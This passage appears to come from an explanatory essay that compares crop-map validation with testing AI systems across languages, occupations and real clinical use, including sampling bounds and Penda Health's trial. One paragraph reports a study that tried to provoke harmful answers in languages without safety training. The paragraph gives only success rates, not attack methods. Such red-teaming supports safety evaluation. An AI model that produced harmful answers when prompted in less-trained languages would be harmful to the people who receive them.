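The formula explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. A buyer choosing a model for Estonian needs to know how each model does in Estonian, and several large models did much worse in it than forecast. As with crop maps, a few local test cases were worth collecting.

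School maths is also a favourable subject because the right answer is the same in every language. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose it for that reason, and note that the right answer to a medical question can differ between regions. Their result therefore provides little evidence about concept shift.

Developers can more easily hold out languages from a later stage of training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gave models safety training in 44 languages and then tried to provoke harmful answers in 60. After this training, the attacks' average success rate was at most 1.2 points higher in the 16 languages without safety training than in the other 44. This result is much better than those of most crop models in distant regions, though the AI models may have learned those 16 languages earlier in their training. The average could also hide a large weakness in one of the 16.

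### Holding out a trade

The nearest equivalent for trades comes from AI agents that learn in simulated settings. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one setting and tested them in others. The settings were household chores, online shopping, science experiments and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one comparison, doubling the training on Sokoban increased the agent's improvement at the puzzle from 36 to 68 percentage points. Its average success rate in the other three settings went from 22% to 21%, which a developer who tested only on Sokoban would have missed.

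These settings are games and simulations, which are easier to define than a real trade. Holding out a whole trade also assumes that its tasks resemble each other. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that good results on some tasks in a domain gave little confidence about other tasks in the same domain. If this holds for accounting, testing a model on a few accounting tasks gives little evidence of how it would do on the others.

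Occupations can at least be listed, and *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) starts from one such list, the US database O*NET. It has 480 questions for 116 occupations, or about four each, taken from trusted sources such as licensing bodies and professional organisations. A model that answered all four questions for an occupation correctly could still be wrong on up to half of similar questions.

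Tasks that need software or equipment are also hard to test. *OccuBench* (2026) covers 65 specialised fields, including nuclear safety monitoring and customs processing, where testers rarely have access to a realistic working environment, so it uses a language model to simulate one. Its developers warn that the results depend on the quality of the simulator, much as a crop model's score depends on the reference map.

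### Grading a random sample of real use

Map auditors draw random points from the whole mapped area. Evaluators could likewise draw random conversations from a chatbot's logs and have experts grade the answers.

A sample without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

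upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. But a setting that makes up 5% of use supplies only about 15 of the 300, so its own bound is about 18%. The last column of the table shows how many random cases from all use a tester would need to lower the setting's own bound to about 1%.

| Setting's share of use | Expected cases among 300 | Upper bound if none fail | Total cases needed for a 1% bound |
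|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 20% | 60 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 15 | 18% | 6,000 |
| 1% | 3 | 63% | 30,000 |

If the tester can tell which conversations belong to the setting, 300 drawn directly from it are enough. Map auditors sample rare classes in the same way. This method does not help with a setting that nobody thought to separate, just as it does not help with an overlooked district on a map. If such a setting made up 1% of the use being sampled, a model that failed there every time would still have a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure.

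*Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety* (2026), a study of energy use and other sustainability questions, drew 200 random queries from a public collection of a million chats and analysed 148 of them. The sample was too small to support conclusions about uncommon uses, such as automating a process. The collection is also biased, so even a random sample from it does not represent any particular product's users.

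In February 2024, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that comments on clinicians' notes and plans. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the early rollout. One had too little documentation to be judged. Of the other 99 answers, the team rated 85 as good or outstanding, 14 as neutral and none as harmful.

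With no harmful answers in 99 cases, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3%. Clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits, and the chain now records more than 1,000 visits a day. At that usage and volume, a 3% rate would mean about 18 harmful answers a day. The audit was good evidence that harmful advice was uncommon, but it could not show that such advice was rare enough for use at this scale.

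The bound also holds only if graders recognise every failure. If they catch only 60%, a sample of 300 with no recorded failures gives a bound of about 1.7% instead of 1%. Automated graders are cheaper, but they proved unreliable in several languages in the joint exercise led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), by the institutes that ran the exercise, recommends that testers vary the grading model and the wording and language of its instructions to see whether the grades change.

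### Reweighting a test to match real use

Experts can seldom grade enough real conversations, but a developer may have many ratings from an earlier test with different questions and different raters. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to estimate from those ratings how people would rate the system in real use. It has the same structure as the weighted prediction-powered inference that Microsoft researchers applied to crop maps:

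estimate = average of m over real use + average of w × (r − m) over the test

Here r is a human rating from the test, and m is a prediction of that rating. The prediction is based partly on ratings from a language model, which rates each answer while playing the part of a person of a given age, background or expertise. The importance weight w matches the test to real use and also corrects for raters who drop out, for example because a conversation is upsetting.

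Suppose 90% of a helpline's test questions are about the weather and 10% are about pests, but farmers ask about each equally often. If people rate the weather answers 80 out of 100 and the pest answers 40, the test average is 76, while the average in use should be 60.

- If the predictions are right (80 and 40), they average 60 in real use. Every difference r − m is zero, so the weights do not matter.
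- If the predictions for pest answers are too high (60 instead of 40), they average 70 in real use. The correct weight for a pest question is 5, because its share rises from 10% to 50%. The correction is 0.10 × 5 × (40 − 60) = −10, which gives 60 again.
- If the predictions are too high and the weight is 4 instead of 5, the correction is −8 and the estimate is 62.

The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. When both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is small if each mistake is small.

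Guerdan and colleagues tested it on two collections of conversations in which they could vary how the test differed from real use. The table shows the average error of each estimate and how often its 95% interval contained the true average.

| Method | Error, helpfulness (1–100) | Interval correct | Error, harmfulness (1–4) | Interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
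| Simulated ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated in two parts | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Using weights alone was worse than making no correction. Weights are hard to estimate for text, which can differ in many more ways than farm fields. The best version learns each weight in one step instead of dividing one estimate by another.

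The evidence is limited. The helpfulness experiment used GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones, so it tested the statistical method but not how well a model can imitate real raters. The harmfulness data had real human ratings, but the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

Like importance weighting in general, the method assumes no concept shift, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics give the same answer the same rating, on average, in the test and in use. If farmers had switched from 130-day to 90-day maize, a planting date that an agronomist had rated as excellent advice for the 130-day maize would keep its high rating even if it no longer suited their crop.

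### Stating the tested range

The area of applicability marks where a crop map's measured accuracy should hold. For general-purpose AI, people would have to describe the tested range in words, and current documents seldom contain enough information to do that.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that collects in one record what developers and outsiders have reported about a test. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each record has space for the test's purpose, intended uses and known limitations, and the tool shows which entries are missing. Unlike the four validation stages for satellite maps, it does not grade the evidence.

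The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 entries filled in, which probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The tool takes much of its background information from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, an empty entry may mean the tool had not collected the information.

Independent repetition was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In about half of 181 sets of results reported by several organisations, the results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

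Filling in a card is voluntary, but in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that regulators should require explicit boundaries on the use of AI that affects people's rights or opportunities. The boundaries would cover tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and the institution would have to show how its tests support use within them.

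The proposed "Validity Case" would set out the evidence for each claim behind a decision. The developer would supply evidence of the model's general abilities, and the hospital or ministry using it would have to show that this evidence applies locally. An assessor could then permit a limited use, ask for more evidence, or reject the claim. The case would also name someone with the power to suspend the system and list changes that require a new test, such as a new model or a different group of patients.

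A rule like this might have helped in Malawi, but only if someone had thought to include the maize that farmers plant in the list of changes. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed template gives no assurance by itself and that nobody has yet tested whether their proposal improves decisions.

### Local trials before a wider release

Penda followed its audit with a trial. It rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious problems. The instructions to the model, GPT-4o, included Kenyan clinical guidelines and information about the clinics. Staff tried the tool before the rollout and found, among other problems, that closing one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing.

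Penda then gave the new version to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated the records without knowing the patients' identities. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error per 14 visits.

The effect on patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model, so both organisations had an interest in a good result, but using outside physicians to rate the visits made the ratings more credible. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%.

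Testing a model with real users can also reverse the result of testing it alone. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important details, and some did not follow good advice.

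*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, organisation and AI version to which a result applies. It treats a single study as evidence about that combination only. It also warns that a developer may update the model during a trial, and that people in the comparison group may use AI on their own.

Updates are less of a problem in plant breeding than in AI. A wheat variety that took several years to test can stay on the market for many more, while an AI company may replace a model within months. Penda built its tool to make switching models easy, which helps it adopt better ones. But the trial tested GPT-4o with particular instructions, and a new model would need at least a new sample of graded cases.

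### How far the comparison with land holds

An auditor can give every part of a country a known chance of selection because the country's area is fixed, but nobody can list everything that people might ask a language model. Mukundan and colleagues point out that past conversations do not determine future ones, because what people type next also depends on the model's answers and the design of the product. An average over past conversations may therefore not hold for later ones.

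Users also change as they learn from an AI tool, whereas a maize field does not change because a satellite has classified it. During Penda's trial, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. That is a good outcome, but it means the cases at the end of the trial differed from those at the start.

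Establishing the correct answer to a medical or legal question is also harder than identifying the crop in a field, because experts may disagree. Privacy limits who can check an AI system's answers. A company can sample its own logs if its terms allow it, but outside auditors usually cannot, and users may not want strangers to read about their health or debts. A field is no harder to inspect than it was ten years ago, but several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

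Some of these differences are smaller than they appear. The auditors of African cropland maps also faced disputed answers, and discarded the points their labellers disagreed on. Graders of AI answers could instead report the disagreement, or count only advice they all consider dangerous. Usage logs give a partial list of real tasks. They leave out people who gave up on the product and people it has not yet reached, but they are a better guide to how the product is used than a list of exam questions.

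Narrow deployments avoid more of these problems. Mukundan and colleagues accept that developers may be able to describe future use defensibly when the workflow is bounded. Every visit to a Penda clinic creates a record, so auditors could draw a random sample of visits, much as a map auditor draws points. The patients and clinicians were known groups, and the Kenyan guidelines gave reviewers a common standard for many answers.

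A farm helpline could do the same. Suppose one opens in a single district of Telangana and records callers' questions with their consent. Staff sort the questions into ten groups, such as pests, fertiliser and planting dates, and agronomists grade 300 random answers from each. At five minutes each, grading all 3,000 answers would take one person 250 hours, or about six weeks. If none of the 300 answers in a group failed, the upper bound on that group's failure rate would be about 1%. That figure would apply only to the callers, season and model version in the sample, so the helpline would need to grade new answers after opening in a second district or changing the model.
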